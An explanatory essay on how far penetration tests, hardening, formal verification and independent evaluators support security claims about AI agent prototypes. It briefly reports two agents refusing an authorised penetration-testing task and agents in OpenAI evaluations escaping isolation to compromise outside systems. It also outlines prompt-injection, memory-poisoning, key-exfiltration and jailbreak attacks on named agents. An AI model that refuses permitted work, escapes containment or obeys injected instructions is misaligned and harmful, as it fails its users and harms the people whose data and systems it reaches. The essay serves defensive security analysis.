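# Penetration testing, production hardening and formal verification as evidence for security claims about AI prototypes

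## Security claims, evidence and prototypes

Computer security deals with keeping a system working as its owner intends while somebody tries to misuse it. A growing share of the systems that need it are agents, programs in which a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) chooses and carries out actions with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. Many agents exist only as prototypes, built to show or study an idea. Developers often call such a prototype secure and support the claim with a penetration test (an authorised, time-limited attempt to break in), production hardening (preparing a system for real use, for instance by removing privileges it does not need) or formal verification (a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets an exact statement of what it must do). How well each of these supports the claim depends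 on what the developer means by "secure".

### The four parts of a security claim

A security claim is a statement that a specific system keeps a specific property against a specific attacker under stated conditions. "The agent is secure" specifies none of these four parts. It doesn't identify the agent's version, the language model it uses or the tools it can call, and it leaves out the property, the attacker and the conditions.

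Security claims traditionally concern confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot alter it) and availability (the system keeps working). *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, adds several more properties, including goal integrity (no attacker redirects the agent from its authorised objective) and the integrity of the agent's memory and of the documents it retrieves. An agent can lose one property and keep another. If an attacker persuades an agent to close every open support ticket but the agent leaks no records, it has lost goal integrity and kept confidentiality.

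A threat model describes who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research tested an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposes repairs. The team's threat model included two attackers. A "contributor" can read the code and file a bug report, and so has to hide malicious instructions in the report and wait for the repository's owner to set the assistant to work on it. An "owner" can also change the code, and so can plant instructions in the files. Either might want to steal data from other people's repositories or run commands on the machines that host the assistant. A developer could honestly claim protection against contributors without claiming anything about owners, provided the threat model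 made this plain.

An AI agent can itself be the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and five other institutions, treats the language model as an untrusted component that outsiders may manipulate and that may also attack the software around it. A threat model limited to outside attackers would not have covered an incident the paper cites, in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

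The same researchers state that their guarantees hold only if the host's operating system, the isolation mechanisms and the component that permits or rejects each action all work correctly, and if every security-relevant action passes through that component before it happens. They note that even if these conditions are met, enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what the user wanted.

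The scope of a test or proof is the set of parts, versions and attack methods it covers. People often confuse scope with the threat model, which is part of the claim rather than the evidence. In their other test, of a platform on which users build their own agents, Eykholt and colleagues sensibly excluded attacks by users who deploy deliberately malicious agents, because such an agent reveals no flaw in the platform. Their results are therefore not evidence about every agent on the platform. A mismatch between a claim and the narrower scope of its evidence is easy to miss because the document making the claim and the one reporting the evidence can both be accurate.

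### Evidence of a flaw and evidence of none

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, defines the term as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat could exploit or trigger. A single vulnerability refutes a security claim if it lets the named attacker break the named property under the stated conditions. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes declaring a system secure as a universal claim, which no amount of favourable evidence can confirm.

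*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) uses sets to explain the asymmetry between showing that something is insecure and showing that it is secure. Let Y be the set of things, such as passwords or software configurations, that will protect an asset from a bad outcome. A break-in shows that the thing in use was outside Y. No observation can show that something is inside Y, because the protection has to last indefinitely and the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. Those years do not show that the password was safe, nor do they refute the prediction that an attacker will eventually guess it.

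A four-part claim reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Herley considers replacing Y with the set of things that meet a list of stated goals, and people can check whether something belongs to that set. However, an attacker may still use a method that the list doesn't cover because nobody had thought of it. Mathematical proof has the same limit, since every proof of security depends on assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do. If a proof wrongly assumes that an attacker cannot carry out some computation, the first successful attack that uses it will reveal the error. But if the proof assumes an attacker stronger than any real one, no observation will ever reveal the mistake, and the developer will keep paying for defences that may be unnecessary.

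A search that finds nothing supports the claim that no flaw exists only to the extent that it would have found a flaw if there had been one. That depends on who searched, for how long, with what access, and in which parts of the system.

### The layers of an AI prototype

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools, and the environment they all run in. For security purposes, it helps to use five layers: the model, the harness (here meaning the code that calls the model), the tools, the host machine, and the data the agent reads. The last two split the environment, because attackers reach them by different routes.

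The model takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. It receives its operator's instructions and any outside material as a single stream, with no reliable marking of which is which. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text in the model's input to make it act against the wishes of its operator or user. Developers can train a model to resist, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something yields a statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that depends on the input and the context.

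The calling code assembles the model's input, interprets its output and passes requests on to the tools, which do the reading, writing and sending. Tools can be dangerous in ways that aren't obvious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which instructions in a code file told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from the developer's machine. The agent then passed the keys to `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Looking up the computer's name sent the keys to a server that the attacker controlled. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly exempted `ping`.

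The tools run on a host, usually a server running a container, which is a compartment with its own files and processes. The data layer is everything the agent reads or remembers, including messages, web pages, database records and notes from earlier sessions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, warns that every component widens the attack surface. Evidence about only one layer, usually the model, is therefore weak evidence about the agent as a whole.

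### An example: the support-ticket agent

Suppose a company builds a prototype agent for its help desk. The agent reads support tickets submitted through a web form, looks up customer records in a database, runs commands in a container to diagnose technical faults, and writes replies. Its developer claims that "a stranger who writes a ticket cannot make the agent disclose another customer's record".

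This is much better than "the agent is secure" because it specifies a property, the confidentiality of customer records, and an attacker with access (the ticket form) and an aim (someone else's record). The developer still needs to specify the system's version, model and list of tools, and to add the missing conditions, including how many tickets the stranger may send. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a guard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time. If each ticket were an independent attempt against such a guard, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tickets would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Real attackers also learn between attempts. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested gave detailed replies even when an injection failed, so an attacker could practise first on their own repository.

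For the claim to hold, something would have to be true in each layer:

- In the model: either it never obeys a ticket that asks for someone else's data, or the other layers make its obedience harmless. Christodorescu and colleagues hold that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly, so a careful developer plans for the second case.
- In the calling code: the customer's identity comes from a login and never from the text of the ticket, where a stranger can type any name. Replies go only to the address on that customer's account.
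- In the tools: the lookup tool refuses every record except that customer's, and checks afresh at each call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario very close to this one, in which a ticket-handling agent relied on stored permission decisions. An attacker who had taken over a third-party scheduling component could then use account functions that should have required a new check for each request.
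- On the host: the container holds no database password and no files from earlier tickets, and it cannot open connections to outside servers. Eykholt and colleagues found a container with unrestricted outbound access, internal service addresses in its settings, and data that persisted from one user's session to another's.
- In the data: text that the stranger wrote never reaches the model while it is working on somebody else's ticket, or can do nothing there if it does.

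The data condition is the easiest to overlook. Even with a perfect lookup tool, an agent that keeps notes on past tickets can leak a customer's record. The stranger's ticket could plant an instruction in the notes. When a real customer writes in a week later, the agent would properly open that customer's record, read the planted instruction and send the record to the stranger's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, in which a malicious document wrote instructions into the app's long-term memory and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

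One layer can also make up for a weakness in another, or undo its protection. A strict lookup tool makes an easily manipulated model much less dangerous, but if a database password is left in the container, the agent can bypass the tool by running a command that reads the database directly.

### What makes a system a prototype

The support agent is a prototype because its developer has not yet settled its code, configuration, users or data. Next week the developer may swap the model for a newer one, add a tool that issues refunds, or replace invented customer records with real ones. Whether a system is a prototype or a product does not depend on how carefully its code is written.

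The UK government's guidance for its own digital services separates the stages similarly. In *How the alpha phase works*, teams build prototypes just complex enough to test an idea, expect to throw the code away, and keep the service closed to the public. *How the beta phase works* describes the next stage, in which the team takes its best idea and starts building it for real, at first for a limited number of invited users and later for anyone who needs it. A release becomes a product when the developer commits to a particular version and configuration for ordinary users and undertakes to maintain it, although products keep changing too.

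The distinction has legal consequences in the EU. Article 4 of the Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced by Prighter, allows a developer to show a non-compliant prototype at a trade fair, or to release unfinished software for a limited period of testing, provided that a visible sign states that it does not comply. Recital 41, in EUR-Lex's official text, adds that a product's compliance should be verified again after a substantial modification that may affect it, and prototypes routinely undergo changes of that size.

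A developer's label for a system can mislead in either direction. The agent-building platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested was meant as a development playground, and it had few restrictions because its makers assumed that users would add safeguards before production. But even with only a prototype's controls, it was already part of an AI service with real users, who might be able to reach files that other users had left behind.

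### Three different questions

Penetration testing, hardening and formal verification address different questions about a system like the support agent. In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines a penetration test as a way of gaining assurance by trying to breach some or all of a system's security with an adversary's tools and techniques, so the result depends on who the testers were and what they tried. Hardening applies a list of controls, while formal verification proves that the program satisfies an exact statement called a specification.

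| | General question | Question for the support agent | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Can these testers break it? | Can two testers with ten days and the ticket form obtain another customer's record? | Reports on it |
| Production hardening | Are these controls in place? | Is the container cut off from outside servers, and free of database passwords? | Changes it |
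| Formal verification | Does this specification hold? | Does the lookup tool's code return only records that belong to the logged-in customer? | Reports on it |

A "yes" in the row for formal verification would not address the note planted in the agent's memory, since the specification covers only the lookup tool. Penetration tests and proofs provide evidence about an existing system, while hardening changes the system, and somebody then has to check that the controls are in place and work. If the developer blocks the container's network access after the penetration test, the test report describes the earlier version of the agent.

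## What a penetration test shows

In a penetration test, testers try to break into a system, see how far they can get, and record each vulnerability they find, with the steps to reproduce it. Each recorded vulnerability is called a finding, and a report with no serious findings is called a clean report. Developers sometimes also use the term "penetration test" for other kinds of security work, which support different conclusions.

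### Scans, audits, bounties and red teams

People most often confuse a penetration test with a vulnerability scan. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes a widely used list of security controls, distinguishes them by what happens after a weakness is found. A scan is an automated check for known weaknesses, while a penetration tester goes on to exploit a weakness and see what an attacker could reach. A scan of the support agent might show that its web server software is outdated and has a known flaw. A tester would use that flaw to get onto the server, look for a database password and try to fetch another customer's record.

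In a code audit, reviewers read the source code and design but may never attack the running system. An article on application testing from SANS, a security-training company, recommends such reviews for problems that outside attacks tend to miss, including design flaws and bugs that appear only when two operations run at the same time. Penetration testers are better at catching configuration and deployment mistakes, which code reviewers may never see.

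A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. It has no fixed team and often no end date, so a year without reports may mean that the system is secure or that nobody looked for flaws.

Red-team exercises are the practice most similar to penetration testing. CIS says they simulate a specific adversary's tactics to show how an organisation would withstand that adversary. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) describes one such scheme, in which testers mimic attackers who want to disrupt a financial firm's important services. The testers target the firm's staff and processes as well as its technology. The Bank calls this intelligence-led penetration testing, so the name alone does not reliably indicate what the testers did.

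### The stages of a test

Suppose the support agent's developer hires two testers for ten days. They first agree on a scope. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (updated in 2024) advises government digital teams to consider the whole system as well as the software. For example, an attacker might persuade a contact centre to change a customer's email address, then use the forgotten-password page to take over the account. If the agent relies on another company's software or servers, the developer legally needs that company's consent before anyone attacks them. Winder's guide for businesses, *Penetration testing*, reports that testers should not try to knock a system offline unless the owner has authorised it. Without that authorisation, a clean report provides little evidence about availability.

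The developer then decides how much to tell the testers. In a black-box test they get only what a stranger would have, in this case the address of the ticket form. In a white-box test they also get the source code, the configuration and the design documents. A grey-box test falls between the two and might include an ordinary customer's login.

Black-box testing is less realistic than it sounds, because a real attacker can take longer than ten days. Jisc, which runs the UK's academic computer network, points out in *Penetration Testing* that customers who withhold information pay testers by the hour to rediscover it. SANS recommends full openness. If a firewall stops the testers, a clean report might be evidence about little except the firewall. The owner should therefore record that the firewall worked and then, where possible, switch it off so that the testers can examine what lies behind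 it.

The testers usually begin by mapping the system, finding out which services respond, what software they run and what the ticket form accepts. Then they try the most likely weak points. They might type another customer's name into a ticket, or ask the agent to run a command that prints its own settings. If the settings contain a database password, they use it to log in to the database without going through the agent. They need to retrieve only one record, preferably an invented customer's, to show that the attack works.

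Testers report how severe each weakness is and how easily an attacker could exploit it. The UK government's guidance also asks them to explain what they did. That explanation matters most when they found nothing, because without it a reader cannot tell whether they searched thoroughly.

After the developer repairs the flaws, the testers repeat their steps to check the repairs. This retest usually covers only the repaired findings. If it succeeds, the developer has a document with no open findings, which looks just like a clean report but supports a weaker conclusion because the original test found serious flaws. SANS warns that where testers find one or two cases of a weakness, the code almost certainly contains more, and a retest limited to the repairs could miss them.

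### What a finding proves and what a clean report leaves open

A reproducible finding proves that a flaw exists because anyone with suitable access can follow the steps and get the same result, such as seeing another customer's record. The proof is equally strong whether an expert planned the attack or someone found it by accident.

However, a finding does not necessarily disprove the developer's security claim. If the ticket form reveals the web server's version number, that is a weakness, but the claim that a stranger cannot obtain another customer's record may still be true.

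A clean report is much harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on the scope, the time, the testers' skill and the version. If the scope excluded the agent's memory, an attacker may still be able to plant a note there. The ten days may have run out before anyone examined the container. The testers may never have attacked a language model before. If the developer switched to a newer model after the test, the report describes a system that is no longer in use. An accurate summary would be that two named testers, given ten days and access to the ticket form, did not obtain another customer's record from version 0.3, which is a much weaker claim than "the agent passed a penetration test".

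### How far a clean report should move a reader

Probability theory shows how much a clean report is worth. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has a serious flaw, and let d be the chance that the test finds the flaw if it is there. A clean report can arise in two ways. Either the system has no such flaw, which has probability 1 − p, or it has one and the testers missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − pd. The probability that the flaw exists despite the clean report, written p', is the second possibility's share of that total:

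p' = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a test has an even chance of finding the flaw, d = 0.5. A clean report then lowers p from 0.5 to 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. A reader who started with p at 0.9 should lower it only to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and so should still expect a serious flaw.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, since a clean report multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − d. Odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1 when d is 0.5. To lower the probability of a flaw from 0.9 to 0.1, the test would need a d of nearly 0.99.

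A prototype usually starts with a high p. Its developer may have put off access controls, and often nobody has attacked it before, so even flaws that are easy to find are still there. In *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, Schneier (2007) gave the result in advance to readers who didn't intend to fix what a test found and didn't need a frightening report to get a budget: "You're vulnerable." That starting assumption fits a new prototype better than a mature product. A very small prototype with few privileges might deserve a lower p, but its developer should be able to explain why.

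Nobody can measure p or d precisely for a particular system, but the formula is still useful. It shows that anyone who treats one clean report as strong evidence of security must believe either that a serious flaw was unlikely to begin with or that the testers would almost certainly have found it.

### How much individual testers find

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how much testers miss. The researchers, from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the AI security company Gray Swan, presented the study at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They had ten professionals attack a university's live computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. The university already required monthly vulnerability scans and strict patching.

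Each professional received $2,000, a prepared attack machine and an account with a student's permissions. The researchers asked for at least ten hours of work. The participants scanned the networks for active services, then got into machines through default passwords, outdated management software and badly written database queries. Several used the passwords they found to gain further privileges.

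Together, the participants found 49 distinct valid vulnerabilities. Each found between 3 and 13, including at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system. Most participants found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Hours of active work did not predict success. The strongest participants checked the output of their automated tools thoroughly by hand, while the weaker ones trusted the tools too much.

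The study's results table lists 69 valid findings across the ten testers, an average of 6.9 each, or about 14 per cent of the 49 known flaws. The average tester's share of all the flaws could be lower than this but not higher, because the 49 include only flaws that at least one tester found, and any that all ten missed would increase the total.

Six participants found a vulnerability in a server-management system with a modern web interface, but no human participant found the same vulnerability on an older server, because current browsers refused to load its page, which used outdated encryption. An AI agent got in by using a command-line tool that skipped the security check. Hiring more testers helps less if they all use the same tools and give up at the same point.

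The 14 per cent figure is closer to the chance that one tester finds one particular flaw, so it should not go straight into the formula as the chance of finding any serious flaw. That chance was evidently high on this network, since all ten participants found a critical flaw. If a prototype had a single serious flaw that was as hard to find as the average one here, a clean report would lower p only from 0.9 to about 0.89.

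A small prototype could differ a lot from this network. Ten hours across 8,000 machines is less than five seconds per machine, whereas two testers with ten days could read every line of a small program and try every tool it offers. However, many of the university's flaws were of familiar kinds, such as default passwords, and a new kind of program may have flaws that testers have not learned to look for. The study's participants might also have found more if they had had the one to two weeks that penetration tests commonly last. But the university's IT staff made their work easier, because they knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

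Lin and colleagues also compared the professionals with AI agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each result before submitting it. The better of two configurations submitted eleven findings, nine of them valid, and came second overall in a ranking that rewarded both severity and technical difficulty. The cheaper configuration cost about $18 an hour, but only six of its eleven findings were valid. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the web server returned a normal response, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. The human testers had a much lower error rate, with 69 of their 71 submissions valid.

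Three other agents submitted no findings, although the network had at least 49 vulnerabilities. Claude Code and a system called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while exploring the network. Their lack of findings was therefore not evidence that the network was secure.

Whether a report is clean also depends on a judgement about severity. One participant found that a directory server gave out details of 27,000 users without requiring a password, and rated this as informational. The study's final rating was critical. A report containing only that finding would have been clean by the participant's rating.

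The study also offers some support for sharing information with testers. ARTEMIS had missed four vulnerabilities that humans found, so the researchers had it look for each one again with hints of varying detail. It found all four at least once. When the hints gave little detail, it often reported minor flaws on the same machine and moved on. The researchers concluded that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to look. Four vulnerabilities are too few to support a firm rule, and human testers may need fewer hints.

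### Is a passed test worth anything?

Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, has long argued that passing a penetration test provides very little assurance. In *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, he calls simple automated security tests a "badness-ometer" because their scale runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". They can show that software is in bad shape, but not that it is secure. He thinks the tests work well on networks because networks consist of fairly familiar parts with known correct settings. They work less well on unusual software, which includes most AI prototypes.

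McGraw also criticizes the timing of penetration tests. *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?* (2005) describes owners who set aside a little time for a test just before release, when fixing a deep flaw has become too expensive. The testers find one or two holes and the developers fix them, which reassures everybody even though the system may be no more secure.

Marcus Ranum, then chief security officer at the security company Tenable, made a more basic objection. He told Winder that if the testers find nothing, the most anyone can conclude is that they found nothing. His objection rests on the asymmetry Herley describes, that a test can prove a system is vulnerable but can never prove it is secure.

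Ranum is right about proof, but he goes too far if he means that a clean report carries no information, because p' is lower than p whenever d is above zero. McGraw's objection is more damaging because it gives reasons to think that d is small in practice. It doesn't rule out better tests, though, and McGraw (2006), writing on a software security mailing list, ranked penetration testing third among the practices he recommends, since bad decisions about the installed system can undo all the benefits of code review and design analysis. He also says the tests show how defences work together, as when a firewall protects an application with an exploitable weakness.

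The UK's NCSC is more favourable, comparing a penetration test to a medical check-up, which can reveal high blood pressure in time for treatment. The UK government says outside testers can help a team check that its own testing is good enough, but advises teams not to rely on them alone. On this view, the test is rather like a financial audit. The team finds and fixes flaws day to day, and the outsiders check whether that work is adequate. If they find a flaw that the team should have caught, the team learns that its own process is failing, and SANS advises it to ask why the flaw was there in the first place.

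These views can be reconciled. McGraw and Ranum are discussing what a passed test shows on its own, while the audit view assumes that the owner has already looked for flaws. In the formula, that earlier work lowers p before the test. A team that has brought p down to 0.5 can lower it to 0.33 by passing a test with a d of 0.5, and it also has other evidence. A prototype's developer often has no established process to audit, and so learns much less from a pass. The developer can still learn a lot from a failure, which is a good reason to commission a test early.

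The owner's motives also affect d. SANS describes teams that treat the test as a final hurdle before launch and therefore tell the testers as little as possible. Such a team is more likely to get a clean report, but that report is weaker evidence of security.

### How results age

A clean penetration test report goes out of date when the system changes. In *Penetration testing*, the UK Health Security Agency therefore requires its teams to test before the first release, at least once a year, and after any significant architectural change. The developer of a prototype may make such a change every week.

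A test result can also become outdated while the system stays the same, because attackers get better. For example, developers have reviewed and tested the Firefox web browser for decades, and anyone can read its source code. Yet early in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 bugs in version 148. In April, Firefox's developer, Mozilla, released version 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found.

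CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One of the bugs that Mozilla disclosed was about 20 years old. Code for transforming documents could make the browser reorganise a table in its memory while another part of the program was still using the old location. Another bug, in the handling of an ordinary web-page element, was 15 years old. These bugs had survived many rounds of human review and automated testing.

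The jump from 22 to 271 doesn't measure the difference between the two models, since the versions of Firefox differed and the amount of effort may have too. The searches also weren't ordinary penetration tests, because Mozilla was examining its own code and could spend longer on it than a hired team usually can. But the vulnerabilities themselves are well attested, since Mozilla had to understand each one to fix it. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla recalls that a few months earlier, open-source projects mostly knew AI-written security reports for being plausible but wrong. Anthropic reports that the same model also found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security.

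A flaw does little harm while no attacker can find it, but it becomes dangerous once attackers have a tool that can, even if the code has not changed since the last penetration test report with no findings. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations, which gave defenders some time, but a lasting security claim cannot depend on attackers never obtaining a comparable model.

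Better tools could also make future clean reports more valuable. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that the browser's defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. If he is right, a clean result from a strong enough model would have a d close to 1. Firefox had not reached that point in April, since Mozilla shipped further fixes in the next two updates to version 150. A prototype is even further from that point, because each new tool or feature can add flaws faster than a search removes them.

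Cheap AI testers make frequent retesting more practical. Running the cheaper ARTEMIS configuration for sixteen hours cost $291, although somebody still had to sort valid findings from false alarms. A developer who cites a penetration test should give its date and the tools and models the testers used, so that readers can judge whether today's attackers have better ones.

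## What independence adds to a test

Developers often describe the penetration tests they cite as independent. A test is independent if the developer does not control its scope, its verdict or its publication. A developer can control only some of these, so readers learn little from the word "independent" alone.

### Six questions about a tester

Suppose the support agent's developer wants somebody to attack the prototype. The company could use its own red team (employees who attack their employer's systems), hire a firm, invite a government institute, or wait for an unpaid outsider to try. These arrangements usually differ as follows:

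| | Own red team | Hired firm | Government institute | Unpaid outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the testers? | The developer | The firm | The state | Nobody involved |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | The state | Nobody |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer | Developer and firm | Developer and institute | The outsider, within the law |
| Who grants access? | The developer | The developer | The developer, for anything not public | Nobody |
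| Who decides on publication? | The developer | Usually the developer | Whoever the agreement names | The outsider |
| Who checks the repairs? | The developer | The firm, if the developer buys a retest | The institute, if testing continues | The outsider, if they try again |

A developer who sets a test's scope can leave out the agent's memory. A developer who controls publication can commission three tests and show customers only the most favorable report. If the developer alone checks the repairs, readers have only its word that they work. A tester employed by the developer may also be tempted to rate a serious finding as minor if their manager wants to launch soon.

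The unpaid outsider is the most independent of the four, but often has nothing to attack because the prototype isn't open to the public. Outsiders do better when a developer publishes its code. A later section describes how outside reviewers found faults even in a formally verified library.

### Independence and skill

The formula for clean reports can be extended to cover dishonest reporting. As before, d is the chance that the testers find a serious flaw if there is one. Let s be the chance that a flaw they find is left out of the published report or played down in it. A clean report can now appear despite a serious flaw if the testers miss it, with probability 1 − d, or if they find it but it is left out or played down, with probability ds. The total is 1 − d(1 − s), so d(1 − s) replaces d in the formula.

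If d and s are both 0.5, a clean report lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to about 0.43. If s were zero, the probability would fall to 0.33. A completely honest team with half the skill (d = 0.25) would also lower it only to about 0.43. Readers who ask only whether the testers were independent learn about s but very little about d.

Independence can raise d in one way, by letting testers examine parts that the developer would rather leave out. It doesn't make them better at finding flaws in the parts they examine. Lin and colleagues recruited professionals who all worked on the same terms and had the same access, yet some found several times as many vulnerabilities as others.

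### The CHECK scheme

Most customers cannot judge a tester's skill, so the UK's NCSC runs a scheme called CHECK that does some of the judging for them. It developed the scheme for central government, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure.

The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) sets requirements for companies and individuals. A company's systems that store customer information must be covered by a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, which covers basic cyber security. The company must also name one person accountable for the whole service and another for its technical quality. A team leader needs government security clearance and a security-testing title at "Principal" level or above from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Other team members need the lower "Practitioner" title.

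The report must give the dates of the test, the machines in and out of scope, any restrictions the customer imposed, and any changes to the boundaries during the test. If the testers covered less than the ideal scope, they must explain why. They must also explain any reduction in a vulnerability's severity rating, which makes it harder to play down a finding quietly. The team leader accountable for the test signs the report.

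The standard requires the testing company to advise against any requested test that will not help the customer understand how vulnerable it is, and to suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the report must record both the advice and the customer's decision. The standard gives the example of a test at the wrong stage of a project. A developer who insists on testing a prototype agent, despite planning to replace half its code next month, might therefore receive a report that includes the company's advice against the test.

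CHECK gives the customer a lot of control, because the customer pays for the test, agrees the scope and receives the report. According to the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), testing companies must also send the NCSC their reports on systems classified below SECRET, and the NCSC samples their work at random. This gives testers a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on pleasing the customer. However, the NCSC keeps the reports confidential and promises never to use them to "name and shame" an organisation, so the public learns only what the customer chooses to publish. The methodology ends with clean-up and a report, and does not include a retest.

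The guide warns that the NCSC has not assessed any company's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as industrial control systems, and tells buyers to verify companies' claims of such expertise themselves. Language models are in a similar position, because the standard lists minimum contents for tests of infrastructure and web applications but not for tests of AI systems. A CHECK team that tested the support agent would examine its ticket form and server to a known standard, but the team's work on the model would depend on whatever experience its members had.

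### Two government institutes at OpenAI

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how both attacked the company's systems under voluntary agreements.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave the team early access to learn how the system was built, and the team attacked the product after its release in July 2025. It found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent through its input, and the combination got past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated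 the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day but doesn't mention whether CAISI tested the repair.

UK AISI examined the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. From May 2025 its team had access to prototypes of unreleased safeguards and to versions of the models without some of their guardrails. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and OpenAI switched off individual defences so that the team could test the others separately. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards for many different requests.

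In each round, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it. The next round began with the repaired system, so the outside testers did check the repairs. The two teams met about once a week until after the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain the classifiers that detect misuse. Several of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

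OpenAI wrote and published this account, but the findings are fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing flaws in its own products. The improvement is harder to judge, because OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger but gives no success rates for the first and last rounds. It adds that, towards the end, developing universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which suggests that such attacks were still possible.

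The early rounds helped OpenAI's engineers, but their results describe prototypes and not the safeguards that users eventually got.

### Independence and access

UK AISI could do all this because OpenAI gave it access. OpenAI disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers found some failures that would have been much harder for a real attacker to reach. Such access makes a report of no failures stronger evidence, but a developer that grants it can attach conditions.

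Independent evaluators usually work under confidentiality. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sometimes has access that the public doesn't. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and the protected information includes details of METR's non-public access and its relationships with AI companies. Readers may therefore not always learn what an evaluator could see.

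In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the design of its models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

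Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom. Those in its lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. So testers don't always have to give up independence to get access, but Anthropic decides which of its testers get the better terms.

OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

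Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). For example, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

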